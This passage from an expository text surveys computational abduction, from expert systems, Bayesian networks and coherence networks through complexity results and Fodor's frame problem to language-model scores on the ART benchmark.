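Medical diagnosis suits a more specialised design. *A New Inference Method for Frame-Based Expert Systems* (Reggia, 1983) bases one on the *set covering* problem in mathematics. People supply lists of disorders and symptoms, and a record of which disorders can cause which symptoms. A set of disorders *covers* the patient's symptoms if it includes at least one possible cause of each. The program looks for the simplest cover.

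Peng and Reggia (1986), in *Plausibility of Diagnostic Hypotheses*, asked what "simplest" should mean for a cover, which is a set of disorders that can together explain all of a patient's symptoms. The simplest cover could be the one with the fewest disorders, or any cover that is *irredundant*, meaning that removing any disorder would leave a symptom unexplained. Suppose a patient has two symptoms, and disorder A can cause both, while B can cause only the first and C only the second. A alone is the smallest cover, but B and C together are also irredundant, because removing either would leave one symptom unexplained.

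Peng and Reggia chose between such covers by calculating their relative probabilities. They considered how likely the disorders in each cover are to cause the symptoms the patient has, how likely they are *not* to cause the symptoms the patient lacks, and how common the disorders are. In their example, disorder A affects 1 per cent of patients, B 10 per cent and C 20 per cent.

| Hypothesis | Symptoms present | Symptoms absent | Commonness | Product |
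|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.010 | 0.00004 |
| B and C | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.028 | 0.013 |
| A, B and C | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.00028 | 0.00003 |

The two common disorders, B and C, are together about 300 times as probable as the single rare one, A. The difference in how common they are contributes a factor of only about three. The symptoms that are present contribute a larger factor, about 40, because B and C each cause their symptom 90 per cent of the time, while A causes the two symptoms only 20 and 10 per cent of the time. A program that looked for the fewest disorders would have ignored both factors.

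Choosing the smallest cover works well if all the disorders are rare and about equally common, and usually cause their symptoms. Peng and Reggia note that in medicine the probabilities vary by factors of up to a million, so they recommend irredundant covers instead. Even these can miss the most probable diagnosis. If a rare disorder can cause all the symptoms but causes one of them only rarely, adding a fairly common disorder that usually causes that symptom can make the diagnosis more probable.

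In this model, a hypothesis means that the listed disorders are present *and all the others are absent*. The program therefore takes into account the absent causes that people in Vrantsidis and Lombrozo's experiments tended to ignore. But Peng and Reggia assume that disorders occur independently and that every symptom is caused by some disorder in the model. The second assumption guarantees that the true diagnosis is among the program's hypotheses, but it fails if a patient has a disease that nobody entered. The program would still give that patient a diagnosis, chosen from a bad lot of hypotheses that all omit the disease.

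### The most probable explanation

A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows from causes to their effects, together with the probability of each effect given its direct causes. It can contain long chains of causes, whereas the simplest set-covering model links disorders directly to symptoms. *Distributed Revision of Composite Beliefs* (Pearl, 1987) uses such networks to find the *most probable explanation*, which is the most probable combination of values for all the unknown variables, given the evidence.

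Looking for the best combination differs from judging each part separately. One of Pearl's examples is a circuit that gives an output exactly when all three inputs are on. There is no output, and a test shows input 2 is on, so input 1, input 3 or both must be off. Suppose input 1 fails 45 per cent of the time and input 3 fails 40 per cent of the time, independently.

| Explanation | Probability given the evidence |
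|---|---|
| Only input 1 is off | 0.40 |
| Only input 3 is off | 0.33 |
| Both are off | 0.27 |

Adding up the rows gives a probability of 0.67 that input 1 is off and 0.60 that input 3 is off. A technician who judged each input separately would conclude that both were off, which is the least probable of the three explanations. The most probable is that only input 1 is off, although even that is more likely to be false than true.

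The wet grass example shows how the answer depends on what the programmer puts into the network. Suppose that it rains on 20 per cent of nights and the sprinkler runs on 10 per cent, independently. Suppose also that each always wets the grass and nothing else does. The probability of rain without the sprinkler is then 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the probability of the sprinkler without rain is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so rain alone is the best explanation.

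Now someone looks outside and sees that the road is dry. The calculation changes if the programmer has included the road and specified that it is dry only 5 per cent of the time when it rains and always dry when it doesn't.

| What happened in the night | Wet grass | Wet grass and a dry road |
|---|---|---|
| Rain only | 0.18 | 0.18 × 0.05 = 0.009 |
| Sprinkler only | 0.08 | 0.08 × 1 = 0.08 |
| Both | 0.02 | 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 |

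The sprinkler alone is now nearly nine times as probable as rain alone. But if the network contains no link between rain and the road, reporting the dry road doesn't change the comparison, and the program still ranks rain above the sprinkler, by 0.18 to 0.08. Its arithmetic is correct, but the network leaves out the fact that rain wets the road, which the user would hardly think to mention.

The logical program behaves in a similar way. Without a rule about the road, it offers rain and the sprinkler before and after the user reports that the road is dry. If the programmer adds the constraint that rain never leaves the road dry, only the sprinkler remains. This is too strong, because the probabilities still leave an 11 per cent chance that it rained. On a morning when it rained but the road had dried, the logical program would exclude the true explanation altogether. (Logic and causal models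 are not as far apart as this contrast may suggest. *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (2025) shows that abductive logic programs without constraints can serve as causal models of the kind Pearl developed, including for questions about what would happen if somebody intervened.)

The way a programmer divides up the possibilities can also change which explanation is most probable. Pearl imagines a man who fears that he has a fatal disease. A test shows that he is 80 per cent likely to be healthy, so the best explanation of the result is that he is healthy. He then imagines ten equally likely futures he might have if he is healthy, such as a trip to the Bahamas or a trip to Afghanistan. Each combination of health with one of these futures has a probability of only 8 per cent, so the disease, at 20 per cent, is now the most probable item on the list.

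Pearl's first remedy is to include only possible causes of the evidence in the explanation. A trip to the Bahamas didn't cause the test result, so it is left out. This deals with the daydreamer but not with someone who divides a real cause too finely, for example by listing three housemates separately instead of treating "a housemate" as one explanation of the crumbs. Pearl concludes that someone has to choose the divisions beforehand according to what matters in practice. A doctor can group ten forms of a disease into one hypothesis if they all need the same treatment, but should separate them if each needs a different drug. This is sensible, but it leaves an important part of the judgement to the person who builds the network.

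### Prices for assumptions

In *Interpretation as Abduction*, Hobbs, Stickel and colleagues (1988) treat interpreting a sentence as finding the best explanation of why it would be true. They built a system named TACITUS at the research institute SRI and used it on casualty reports, which are short messages about broken machinery.

One such message reads "Disengaged compressor after lube-oil alarm." A reader has to work out which compressor the writer means and how the lubricating oil is connected with the alarm. Because "after" refers to an event here, the reader also has to take "alarm" to mean that the alarm sounded. TACITUS turns the sentence into a list of logical statements and tries to prove each one from its knowledge base. It may assume any statement it can't prove, but each assumption adds a penalty.

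Hobbs and colleagues give example costs, in dollars, for assumptions the program might make. Assuming that an unfamiliar thing exists costs $1 if the writer used "a", which normally introduces something new, and $10 if the writer used "the", because the reader should already be able to identify the thing. Leaving the connection between "lube-oil" and "alarm" unexplained costs $20, since finding that connection is much of the task. The program chooses the interpretation with the lowest total cost.

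The rules in the knowledge base have weights, which are multiplied by the cost of assuming a fact to give the cost of assuming each of its possible causes. Suppose a text states two facts, each of which costs $10 to assume. The first would follow from P and Q together, and the second from Q and R together. All the weights are 0.6, so P, Q and R cost $6 each. Explaining only the first fact means assuming P and Q for $12, which is more than the $10 it costs to assume the fact itself. But explaining both facts means assuming P, Q and R for $18, which is less than the $20 it costs to assume both facts, because Q is counted only once. The program therefore avoids speculating about isolated facts but accepts a deeper explanation that connects several of them, which is roughly what philosophers mean by unification.

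Hobbs and colleagues also found a way to use knowledge that nobody had fully written down. One message reads "Flow obstructed. Metal particles in lube oil filter." The obstructed fluid is presumably the lubricating oil, but not every fluid is lubricating oil. The researchers therefore wrote a rule that a fluid with certain further properties is lubricating oil, and labelled those properties "etc". The program can never prove "etc", but it can assume it at a penalty, and so make a guess that a strict rule would forbid. The programmer still has to decide how large the penalty should be.

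In principle, these weights should depend on how often one thing goes with another in the relevant texts, but Hobbs and colleagues set them by "a rough, intuitive sense" of how much each condition contributes, then adjusted them on sample texts. The best-scoring interpretation is therefore the most plausible one only to the extent that the programmers' intuitions about the weights are good.

### Supporting and competing claims

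*Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence* (Thagard 1997) describes ECHO, a program by the philosopher Paul Thagard that needs no probabilities. The user has to enter which claims are observations, which claims explain others, and which contradict each other. ECHO then builds a network with positive links between a hypothesis and whatever it explains, and between hypotheses that explain something together. The more hypotheses an explanation needs, the weaker its links, so simpler explanations have an advantage. ECHO puts negative links between claims that contradict each other, and between rival hypotheses that explain the same evidence.

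Each claim has an activation between −1 (rejected) and 1 (accepted). The activation of most claims starts at 0, while a special unit linked to the observations stays at 1. At every step, ECHO adds up the activations of a claim's neighbours, each multiplied by the weight of its link. If this sum, n, is positive, a claim with activation a changes to

0.95a + n(1 − a).

If n is negative, it changes to 0.95a + n(a + 1). The program repeats this until the activations stop changing.

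Thagard tests ECHO on one of Pearl's examples. Holmes is at work when his neighbour Watson telephones to say that Holmes's burglar alarm is ringing. A burglar or an earthquake could have set it off, or Watson, a practical joker, could be joking. Then Holmes hears a radio report of an earthquake. The earthquake explains both the report and the alarm, so ECHO accepts it and rejects the burglary. If Holmes knows that earthquakes rarely trigger his alarm, the user can weaken the link between the earthquake and the alarm. The user can also enter how common burglaries are.

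*Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (Thagard and Verbeurgt, 1997) defines what ECHO is meant to achieve. We divide the claims into accepted and rejected ones. A positive link is satisfied if its two claims are both accepted or both rejected, and a negative link is satisfied if one is accepted and the other rejected. The best division is the one whose satisfied links have the greatest total weight.

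We can apply this to the wet grass, using ECHO's usual link strengths of 0.04 for positive links and 0.06 for negative ones. Accepting the wet grass and the rain but rejecting the sprinkler satisfies the positive link between rain and grass and the negative link between the two causes, which scores 0.10. Accepting the sprinkler without the rain also scores 0.10, while accepting both causes scores only 0.08. The method therefore favours a single cause, but rain and the sprinkler are tied. If we add the dry road as an observation that contradicts rain, the sprinkler's score rises to 0.16 and the rain's stays at 0.10.

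ECHO starts with a preference for one cause, even when two could easily occur together. Thagard recognises that a patient may have two diseases, but thinks scientists normally treat hypotheses about the same evidence as competitors. For example, a meteorite and a fall in sea level could both have contributed to the extinction of the dinosaurs, yet scientists generally argue for one or the other. Thagard may be right about scientists, but treating two causes as competitors doesn't make the second one less probable.

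Thagard's main argument for ECHO is that it requires much less information than a network of Pearl's kind. His largest ECHO network, about the dispute between Copernicus and Ptolemy, has 143 claims. By his count, a Pearl network would need 45,348 conditional probabilities to represent it, and only 469 of them could come directly from ECHO's links. Nobody has such probabilities for sixteenth-century astronomy. Thagard expects ECHO to suit social and scientific reasoning best, and probabilities to suit games of chance.

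An activation of 0.7 in ECHO doesn't mean a probability of 0.7, and it can't be checked against how often such claims are true. Thagard chose the usual link strengths mainly because they made the networks settle quickly. ECHO also can't work out that an earthquake would explain a ringing alarm. The user has to enter that, so a person has already used much of the relevant world model before the program starts.

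### Writing down what everyone knows

All five designs depend on people to supply the knowledge, which can work fairly well in a limited field. Peng and Reggia list several diagnostic programs that reason abductively, including INTERNIST-1, which Harry Pople, Jack Myers and Randolph Miller developed at the University of Pittsburgh. Its knowledge base recorded how strongly each symptom suggested a disease and how often patients with that disease had the symptom. It covered roughly 500 diseases and took about 15 person-years to build.

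In 1982 the developers of INTERNIST-1 reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* how it had done on 19 difficult cases the journal had published. Of the 43 confirmed diagnoses in these cases, INTERNIST-1 found 25, the hospital doctors found 28, and the experts who discussed the cases for the journal found 35. The developers judged the program too unreliable to use with patients. Among other faults, it couldn't reason about anatomy or the order in which symptoms appeared, and it sometimes attributed a symptom to the wrong cause.

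INTERNIST-1's builders could consult textbooks and an experienced physician, and they could decide which diseases to include. Everyday explanation has no such limit on what may be relevant. To explain wet grass well, a program may need the facts that roads dry faster in the sun, that trees keep rain off them, that sprinklers sometimes spray the road, that dew wets grass, and that neighbours wash their cars. Any of these could change the figure of 5 per cent for a dry road after rain or add a new explanation, and few people would think to list them all in advance.

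The best-known attempt to write down everyday knowledge is Cyc, which the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984. His team entered the knowledge by hand in a formal language, including facts so obvious that no encyclopedia would print them. In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules. By 2017 it contained about 24.5 million statements and had taken well over 1,000 person-years of work. Rules and statements aren't quite the same unit, but the job was clearly far larger than Lenat expected.

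The statements also interacted in ways that their writers hadn't foreseen. The textbook *Deep Learning* (2016), by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, recounts how Cyc failed to understand a story about a man named Fred shaving in the morning. Its knowledge base included the fact that people have no electrical parts, but Cyc treated the electric razor Fred was holding as part of "Fred while shaving". It therefore detected a contradiction and asked whether Fred was still a person while shaving. Distinguishing what people hold from what they are made of could correct this, but nobody had thought the distinction necessary until the program went wrong.

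Even a complete set of such facts wouldn't be enough to rank explanations. Somebody would also have to enter how much more often people have midnight snacks than burglars stop to eat, and the same for every other pair of explanations a user might compare.

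## Why finding the best explanation is hard to compute

Even if somebody entered all of that knowledge, the program could take too long to find the best explanation. There may be too many combinations of causes to compare, and it may take too long to work out which of the program's millions of facts are relevant to the case. Computer scientists have studied the first problem mathematically, while philosophers have argued mostly about the second.

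### Too many combinations

A machine with 30 possible faults could have any combination of them at once, so there are 2³⁰ possible combinations, or just over a billion. A program that checked a million combinations a second would finish in about 18 minutes. With 60 possible faults, the same program would need more than 36,000 years.

Knowledge of the world can reduce the number of explanations to check. The number of possible sets of INTERNIST-1's roughly 500 diseases has 151 digits. If we assume that no patient has more than three diseases at once, only about 21 million sets remain. A program that checks a million sets per second could check them all in 21 seconds, but it would misdiagnose any patient with more than three diseases.

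A problem with a large number of combinations can still be easy if there is a shortcut. If each of the 30 faults lit its own warning lamp, you could find the right set among a billion by checking 30 lamps. Computer scientists usually show that a shortcut is unlikely by proving that a problem is *NP-hard*.

NP is a class of problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check. For example, it is quick to check that five disorders account for all of a patient's symptoms, but finding five that do may take much longer. "Quick" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square, instead of doubling with every added possible disorder. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for every problem in NP, including many timetabling and packing problems for which people have searched for decades without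 finding one. Most computer scientists believe that no quick method exists for any NP-hard problem, though nobody has proved it.

NP-hardness concerns a problem's worst cases, so an NP-hard problem may still be manageable in practice. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. It is NP-hard, but programmers have written fast solvers for it that are very useful.

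### What makes the search easy or hard

In 1991 Tom Bylander and colleagues proved that finding the most plausible combination of hypotheses that explains all the data is NP-hard in general, and they identified what makes it hard.

Finding *an* explanation is quick if the hypotheses never conflict and each explains the same facts whatever else is true. A program can list every disorder, then go through the list once, deleting each disorder it can remove without leaving a symptom unexplained. For 30 disorders, that takes 30 steps. In the earlier example, disorder A can cause both symptoms, B only the first and C only the second. If the program considers A first, it deletes A and ends with B and C. If it considers B first and then C, it deletes both and ends with A alone. The method always finds an explanation if there is one, but which one it finds depends on the order in which it considers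 the disorders.

The method fails if some hypotheses exclude each other. A valve can't be stuck open and stuck closed at once, so the program can't start with every hypothesis on the list. It has to choose one or the other for each valve, and an early mistake may not show up until the program checks the last symptom. The method also fails if one hypothesis can cancel another's effects, as when one fault overheats a room and another chills it.

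| How the hypotheses interact | Finding one explanation | Finding a best explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No conflicts, and no two equally plausible | Quick | Quick |
| No conflicts, but no strict order of plausibility | Quick | NP-hard |
| Some exclude each other | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Some cancel each other's effects | NP-hard | NP-hard |

In the top row, the program can find a best explanation by considering the least plausible hypotheses for deletion first. This explanation is best only in the sense that no other is better. Roughly, Bylander and colleagues count one combination as better than another only if it is no larger and each of its hypotheses is at least as plausible as a counterpart in the other. One rare disease makes a smaller combination than two common ones, but it is less plausible than either of them, so neither combination is better. Even in this easy case, finding out whether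 another explanation is also best is NP-hard. Harman's rule requires an explanation that is better than all its rivals, so anyone following it would want to know whether there is another.

Doctors often ask whether a patient's symptoms could be due to a particular disease, such as cancer. Answering that can be harder than finding just any explanation. *Abductive and Default Reasoning* (Selman and Levesque, 1990) showed that a program can generate some non-trivial explanations quickly, but that deciding whether any explanation contains a given hypothesis is NP-hard. A popular procedure for finding explanations was already known to be slow, but perhaps only because it sometimes had to list an enormous number of them. The paper showed that the problem remains hard even when the answer is short.

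### When checking an explanation is hard too

In logic-based abduction, even checking a single explanation can be slow. *Compilability of Abduction* gives the example of a document that fails to compile in the typesetting program TeX, perhaps because the user has the wrong version. To check this explanation, we have to show that it is consistent with what we know about TeX and that, combined with that knowledge, it implies the error. If that knowledge can include arbitrary logical formulas, no quick method is known for either test.

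Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob proved in 1995 that this makes the general problem harder than the problems in NP, on standard assumptions. A program that could instantly solve any problem in NP could check each proposed explanation quickly, but it would still have to search through exponentially many of them, and nobody knows a quick way to do that even with that ability.

In *A Fine-Grained Complexity View on Propositional Abduction* (2025), Lagerkvist, Maizia and Schmidt report some methods that are faster than trying every possibility, including the first for a problem at Eiter and Gottlob's level of difficulty. This is progress, but a method can beat exhaustive search and still be too slow to use. If each extra variable multiplied the running time by 1.8 instead of 2, the program would be about 24 times faster with 30 variables, but with 100 it would still need more than 10²⁵ steps.

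### The most probable explanation in a network

Using probabilities doesn't avoid the problem. Finding the most probable explanation in a Bayesian network is NP-hard in general.

That explanation covers every unknown variable, but often we care about only some of them and want their most probable combination, whatever the others may be. Computer scientists call this problem MAP, short for "maximum a posteriori". In Pearl's example of the man who feared a fatal disease, we get the sensible answer if we ask only whether he is healthy, not which of ten futures awaits him. But the program must add up the probabilities of the ten futures before comparing anything, and in a large network such a sum can have billions of terms.

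Park and Darwiche (2004) proved in *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations* that MAP belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists think is much harder than NP. They also considered *polytrees*, networks with at most one path between any two variables, where the most probable explanation is quick to find but MAP is still NP-hard.

Johan Kwisthout, a computer scientist at Radboud University, has studied when these problems become manageable. According to the summary of his results in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023), the most probable explanation is quick to find if the network has a low *treewidth* or if that explanation is highly probable. MAP is quick to solve only if both conditions hold. Treewidth measures how interconnected a network is, roughly by how many variables a program must track at once as it works through the network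 piece by piece.

The best explanation is easier to find when it is highly probable. Rival combinations exclude each other, so at most ten of them can each have a probability of 0.1 or more. A program looking for an explanation that probable can drop any partial combination whose probability falls below 0.1, and it never has more than ten to follow. But it is hard for a detailed explanation to be that probable. If an explanation specifies 100 independent details, each 95 per cent certain, its probability is only about 0.006.

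### What approximation can and can't rescue

We seldom need the very best explanation, but Kwisthout (2015) points out that MAP is also intractable to approximate. An approximation in the usual sense guarantees an answer whose value is within some bound of the best answer's value, which might not be what we want anyway. In Pearl's circuit, the second-best explanation was over 80 per cent as probable as the best, but it would send the technician to a different part.

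Another common approach is *sampling*. In its simplest form, a program uses the network to generate imaginary cases at random, keeps those that match the evidence, and counts how often each cause appears among them. Kwisthout (2016) notes in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* that estimating probabilities by sampling is also intractable in general. The simplest form shows why. If the evidence consists of ten independent findings, each with a probability of 0.1, only one imaginary case in ten billion will match it. Sampling this way is therefore hardest when the evidence is surprising, which is also when an explanation is most needed.

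These results are awkward for psychologists who describe people as Bayesian reasoners. When critics object that the calculations would take too long, these psychologists often answer that the mind approximates them. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, reply that the approximations are intractable too if the problems can take any form. They accept that brains might still use such methods, but argue that if the methods are fast enough, something about the problems people face must make them so, and a psychologist should say what it is. Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are Epistemically Rational?*, also thinks it is mistaken to say that the mind approximates Bayesian rationality, if "approximation" has a reasonable meaning.

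Methods without guarantees do better in practice. Park and Darwiche tested approximations of this kind and got accurate answers in many cases. Some of their methods work on networks too complex for exact calculation. A hospital could reasonably use such a program if the program had done well on past patients, even though nobody could prove it would do well on the next one.

### Fodor's argument

All of these results start from a given list of the possible causes and what each would lead to. People facing an everyday puzzle have no such list and have to find the relevant facts among everything they know.

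The philosopher Jerry Fodor was a leading defender of the idea that thinking is computation. But in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) and *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), he argued that computation can't explain abduction. He was more optimistic that it could explain perception, because perception uses limited information. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has just measured them. General reasoning has no such limit, and Fodor thought two of its features made it hard to explain as computation.

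The first reason is that any belief may turn out to be relevant to any other. Fodor's term for this is *isotropic*. *What's the Problem with the Frame Problem?* (Chow, 2013) gives the example of wondering whether there is beer in your friend's fridge. Tonight's football result, which seems irrelevant, matters if your friend's team was playing and he drinks too much whenever it wins.

The other is that some merits of a belief depend on the whole system of beliefs around it. Fodor called this feature *Quinean*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. Simplicity is his main example. Slightly simplified, the argument runs:

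1. A classical computer processes a symbol according to its form, which is the same wherever the symbol appears.
2. How much a belief simplifies or complicates a theory or plan depends on the rest of that theory or plan. The belief that there will be no wind tomorrow complicates a plan to sail to Chicago, but not a plan to drive there.
3. People take such differences into account when they reason.
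4. So a classical computer can't reason as people do.

Fodor thought that a computer examining the whole belief system at once would have to take in far too much information.

Ludwig and Schneider (2008), in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*, find a mistake in this argument. Fodor assumes that if a belief contributes the same thing everywhere, it must have the same effect everywhere. But a gram of matter added to the Moon hardly changes its size, while the same gram added to a star about to collapse could change its size enormously. Fodor himself noticed that adding "John loves Mary" to a text always contributes three words, but makes the total number of words even if it was odd and odd if it was even.

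The program TACITUS shows that a computer can work in this way. It only added up fixed penalties for assumptions, yet it still favoured an assumption that unified two facts. So Fodor was wrong that a process using only local features can't respond to simplicity. But TACITUS had only a few candidate assumptions to score, and it is much harder to say how a reasoner with millions of beliefs would find the right few.

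### The frame problem

Ludwig and Schneider call this the relevance problem and distinguish it from Fodor's argument about simplicity. Both are often called the *frame problem*, a name that originally meant something narrower. In 1969 John McCarthy and Pat Hayes asked how to tell a logic-based program what an action leaves unchanged. If a robot moves a ball across a room, the ball's position changes, but its colour and the sizes of the other objects don't. A person takes this for granted, but the program needed a separate statement for each property that each action leaves unchanged. With 1,000 properties and 100 actions, that could mean nearly 100,000 statements.

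Chow reports that non-monotonic logics, in which new premises can overturn a conclusion, have largely solved this original problem. They let a program assume that things stay as they are unless it has a reason to think otherwise. It is harder to say what counts as a reason. Moving a ball doesn't usually change the positions of other objects, but it does if the ball knocks something over.

Checking every belief for relevance doesn't solve this, because the program would still have to examine every belief. Beliefs can also be relevant only in combination. For example, the football result is relevant to the beer only together with a belief about your friend's drinking. A million beliefs make about 500 billion pairs, so the search for relevant beliefs can also involve too many combinations to check.

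### Is everyday reasoning like science?

Fodor took many of his examples from the history of science. Pinker (2005), in *So How Does the Mind Work?*, replies that thousands of scientists produce a scientific inference over many years, with instruments and criticism from their peers, while one brain makes a common-sense inference in a few seconds. Carruthers makes the same point in *On Fodor's Problem*. According to Pinker, Fodor's whole answer was that human cognition is very unlikely to have changed radically a few hundred years ago. That doesn't address the objection, because a scientific community can do things that none of its members could do alone.

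This reply addresses the demand that a reasoner consult everything it believes, which people plainly don't do. In Connell's experiment, many students saw no connection between a misspelled word and a smashed vase until someone asked them for one. *Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge, and Practical Reason* argues that Fodor relied on a standard of rationality that nobody could meet, and that we should replace it with one that people could meet, at least in principle.

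But the reply doesn't explain the beer example. One person can work out that there is probably no beer left without the help of a research community, even though this requires connecting a football result with a fridge. People miss many such connections, but they find enough of them that their success needs explaining.

### Stopping the search early

Many philosophers think people manage to find good explanations by using *heuristics*, quick rules based on only a few cues. Fodor objected that choosing a heuristic is as hard as the original problem. For example, someone unsure whether to invest in potato futures might follow Jones's advice, but whether they should depends on what else they believe about Jones and the market.

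Pinker answers that people's investment decisions are far less reliable than this objection assumes, since many people just take the advice of a brother-in-law or a confident stranger. Chow adds that a few features of a situation could trigger a heuristic automatically, so nobody has to choose it. These answers seem enough to stop Fodor's regress.

Chow still thinks that heuristics solve only half of the problem, because they can limit how many facts a person considers but don't ensure that those facts are relevant. For example, a rule that always considered the last ten things you had heard would be fast but mostly useless. Fodor's opponents rightly answer that nobody has to find the relevant facts every time, but a theory should also explain why people succeed as often as they do.

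Pinker's explanation is that the mind divides the world into domains, each with its own guiding ideas. We predict how a rock will bounce from its size and shape, and what a person will do from their opinions and wants. This rules out many pointless questions, such as what the rock thinks. Carruthers similarly argues that mental processes are fast enough only if each draws on a restricted store of information. He then has to explain how people combine facts from different stores, and suggests that they do so through sentences of ordinary language.

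### Networks that record what to ignore

A Bayesian network records which facts a program can ignore once certain others are known. A falling barometer makes rain more probable, and therefore wet grass too. But once we know that it rained, the barometer reading doesn't change the probability that the grass is wet. A full table of probabilities for 30 yes-or-no variables would need over a billion entries, whereas a network in which each variable has at most three direct causes needs at most 240.

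Networks also weaken the link between Fodor's two worries, that anything may be relevant and that reasoning would take too long. In a tree-shaped network, a path connects any two variables, so a fact about one can affect any other. Yet calculations are quick, because influence passes step by step from one variable to the next. Reasoning becomes slow when the connections are densely tangled, and Fodor's claim that any belief *may* matter doesn't show that people's beliefs are tangled that way.

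However, the network doesn't determine which variables should be connected. In the wet-grass example, the dry road made no difference until somebody entered the link between roads and rain. Chow makes a similar complaint about successful programs in general, including search engines, which some philosophers offer as models of how people retrieve relevant facts. In his view, the programmers had already decided what was relevant to what, and nobody has explained how they did it.

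The complaint has less force against systems that learn their own connections. Pinker describes networks of linked beliefs, similar to Thagard's ECHO, that can learn the strength of their links from experience of what goes together. Thinking of liquid mercury might remind a person that liquid water freezes when cold, which suggests that mercury could be solid too. The person recalls the relevant fact without an exhaustive search. In the early 2000s Carruthers doubted that networks without separate symbols for separate ideas could explain structured thought, because they had succeeded mostly at recognising patterns. Learned systems can now do far more, so his evidence is out of date.

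Pinker's example works because mercury and water have something obvious in common. Another of his examples links two subjects that don't, radioactive decay and art. A change in physicists' understanding of decay could alter the dates of cave paintings, and so change ideas about how old art is, how universal it is and even how to define it. A physicist who revised a decay rate would probably not think of art until an archaeologist had used the new rate to date the paintings.

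## How language models rank explanations

A language model learns whatever it knows about snacks and burglars from text, so nobody has to give it rules about them before asking which better explains some crumbs. It stores what it has learned in billions of numerical weights, where people can't look up a particular fact as they could in a hand-written knowledge base.

### Scoring the wording and asking for a judgement

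A language model divides text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. During training it predicts the next token in a passage, and the training procedure adjusts its weights to make the actual next token more probable. Predictions improve when the weights capture which events usually go together, because people mostly write about events that make some sense. Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions. *Reasoning models* write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers also reward them for correct answers to problems.

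We can use a language model's next-token predictions to score an explanation by how probable its wording is. Given "There are crumbs on the table because", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. We multiply the probabilities of successive tokens to get the probability of a whole continuation, such as "my housemate had a snack", and compare it with the probability of another, such as "a burglar stopped to eat".

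A language model assigns probabilities to sentences, and these can rank explanations differently from the probabilities of the events described. Suppose the model gives a total probability of 0.1 to sentences saying that a housemate had a snack, spread evenly over 1,000 wordings, and 0.001 to sentences saying that a burglar did, spread evenly over five. Each housemate sentence then has a probability of 0.0001 and each burglar sentence 0.0002, so the burglar sentences rank higher even though the housemate explanation is a hundred times as probable. Longer sentences also tend to score lower, because each extra token multiplies the probability by another factor below 1. The scores also depend on the source of the text, and *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the internet overrepresents unlikely events and contains a great deal of fiction.

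Another way to rank two explanations is to put both in the prompt, label them A and B, and ask the model which is more plausible. We then compare only the probabilities it gives to the tokens "A" and "B", so an explanation in common wording has no direct advantage over one in rare wording. To predict the right letter reliably, the model has to use what it has learned about the events.

### Two observations and two hypotheses

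Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning*, made a test of such comparisons, named ART. Each item gives two observations, O₁ and O₂, and two hypotheses about what happened in between. The task is to choose the more plausible hypothesis. They describe this as finding the hypothesis h with the higher value of

P(h | O₁) × P(O₂ | h, O₁).

This is a prior times a likelihood, as in the odds formula, with the first observation as background knowledge. In one of their examples, Carl goes to a shop desperate to find flour tortillas for a recipe, and leaves very frustrated. The two candidate explanations are that the cashier was rude and that the shop had corn tortillas but no flour ones. The second is better, but only because Carl wanted flour tortillas. A program that leaves out his errand when it assesses his frustration will choose the rude cashier, because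 rudeness annoys most shoppers and few of them care which tortillas a shop stocks.

The observations in ART are the beginnings and endings of very short stories. Online workers wrote plausible middles, and other workers changed up to five words in each to make it implausible. The researchers then kept the pairs that BERT, a Google language model from 2018, could not easily distinguish. This filter cut BERT's accuracy by about 20 percentage points, from over 88 per cent, so part of the gap between BERT and people in 2019 came from choosing items that BERT got wrong.

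The best version of BERT scored 68.9 per cent on the final test, where guessing would give 50. Given only the two hypotheses, BERT still scored 59.5 per cent. Some of the altered hypotheses must have been odd enough to spot without the observations, so a model can sometimes choose correctly without explaining anything.

Models have since matched the original human score. The newer results come from *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, and *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 27 test sets published in November. The same researcher led both studies.

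| System | Tested | Direct answer | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2019 | 68.9% | – |
| GPT-4o | Early 2026 | 87.2% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | Early 2026 | 87.2% | – |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | November 2026 | 88.0% | 93.3% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | November 2026 | 94.0% | 93.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | November 2026 | 91.3% | 92.0% |
| Three people, by majority vote | 2019 | 91.4% | – |

The November scores use only 50 items, so one item is worth two percentage points and the differences among the top scores mean little. A decision system named Jev, which isn't a language model, scored 86.7 per cent on the same items. ART is now too easy to be useful for telling good systems apart.

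The human score is also less reliable than it looks. In Arthur's (2026) *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, 120 people each answered 40 of 160 ART items as quickly as they could while staying accurate, and they averaged 78.8 per cent. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and afterwards "they" have to make something seem like part of the act. The right answer is that Alec's phone rang during a performance, and the wrong one is that Alec jumped up in front of everyone.

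People and models struggled with the same items. People averaged 82.5 per cent on the items that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got right and 47.8 per cent on those it got wrong. These figures imply that R1 answered about 89 per cent of the items correctly, ten points better than the average participant. Seven reasoning models also tended to write longer chains of reasoning for the items that took people longer, even after Arthur allowed for text length.

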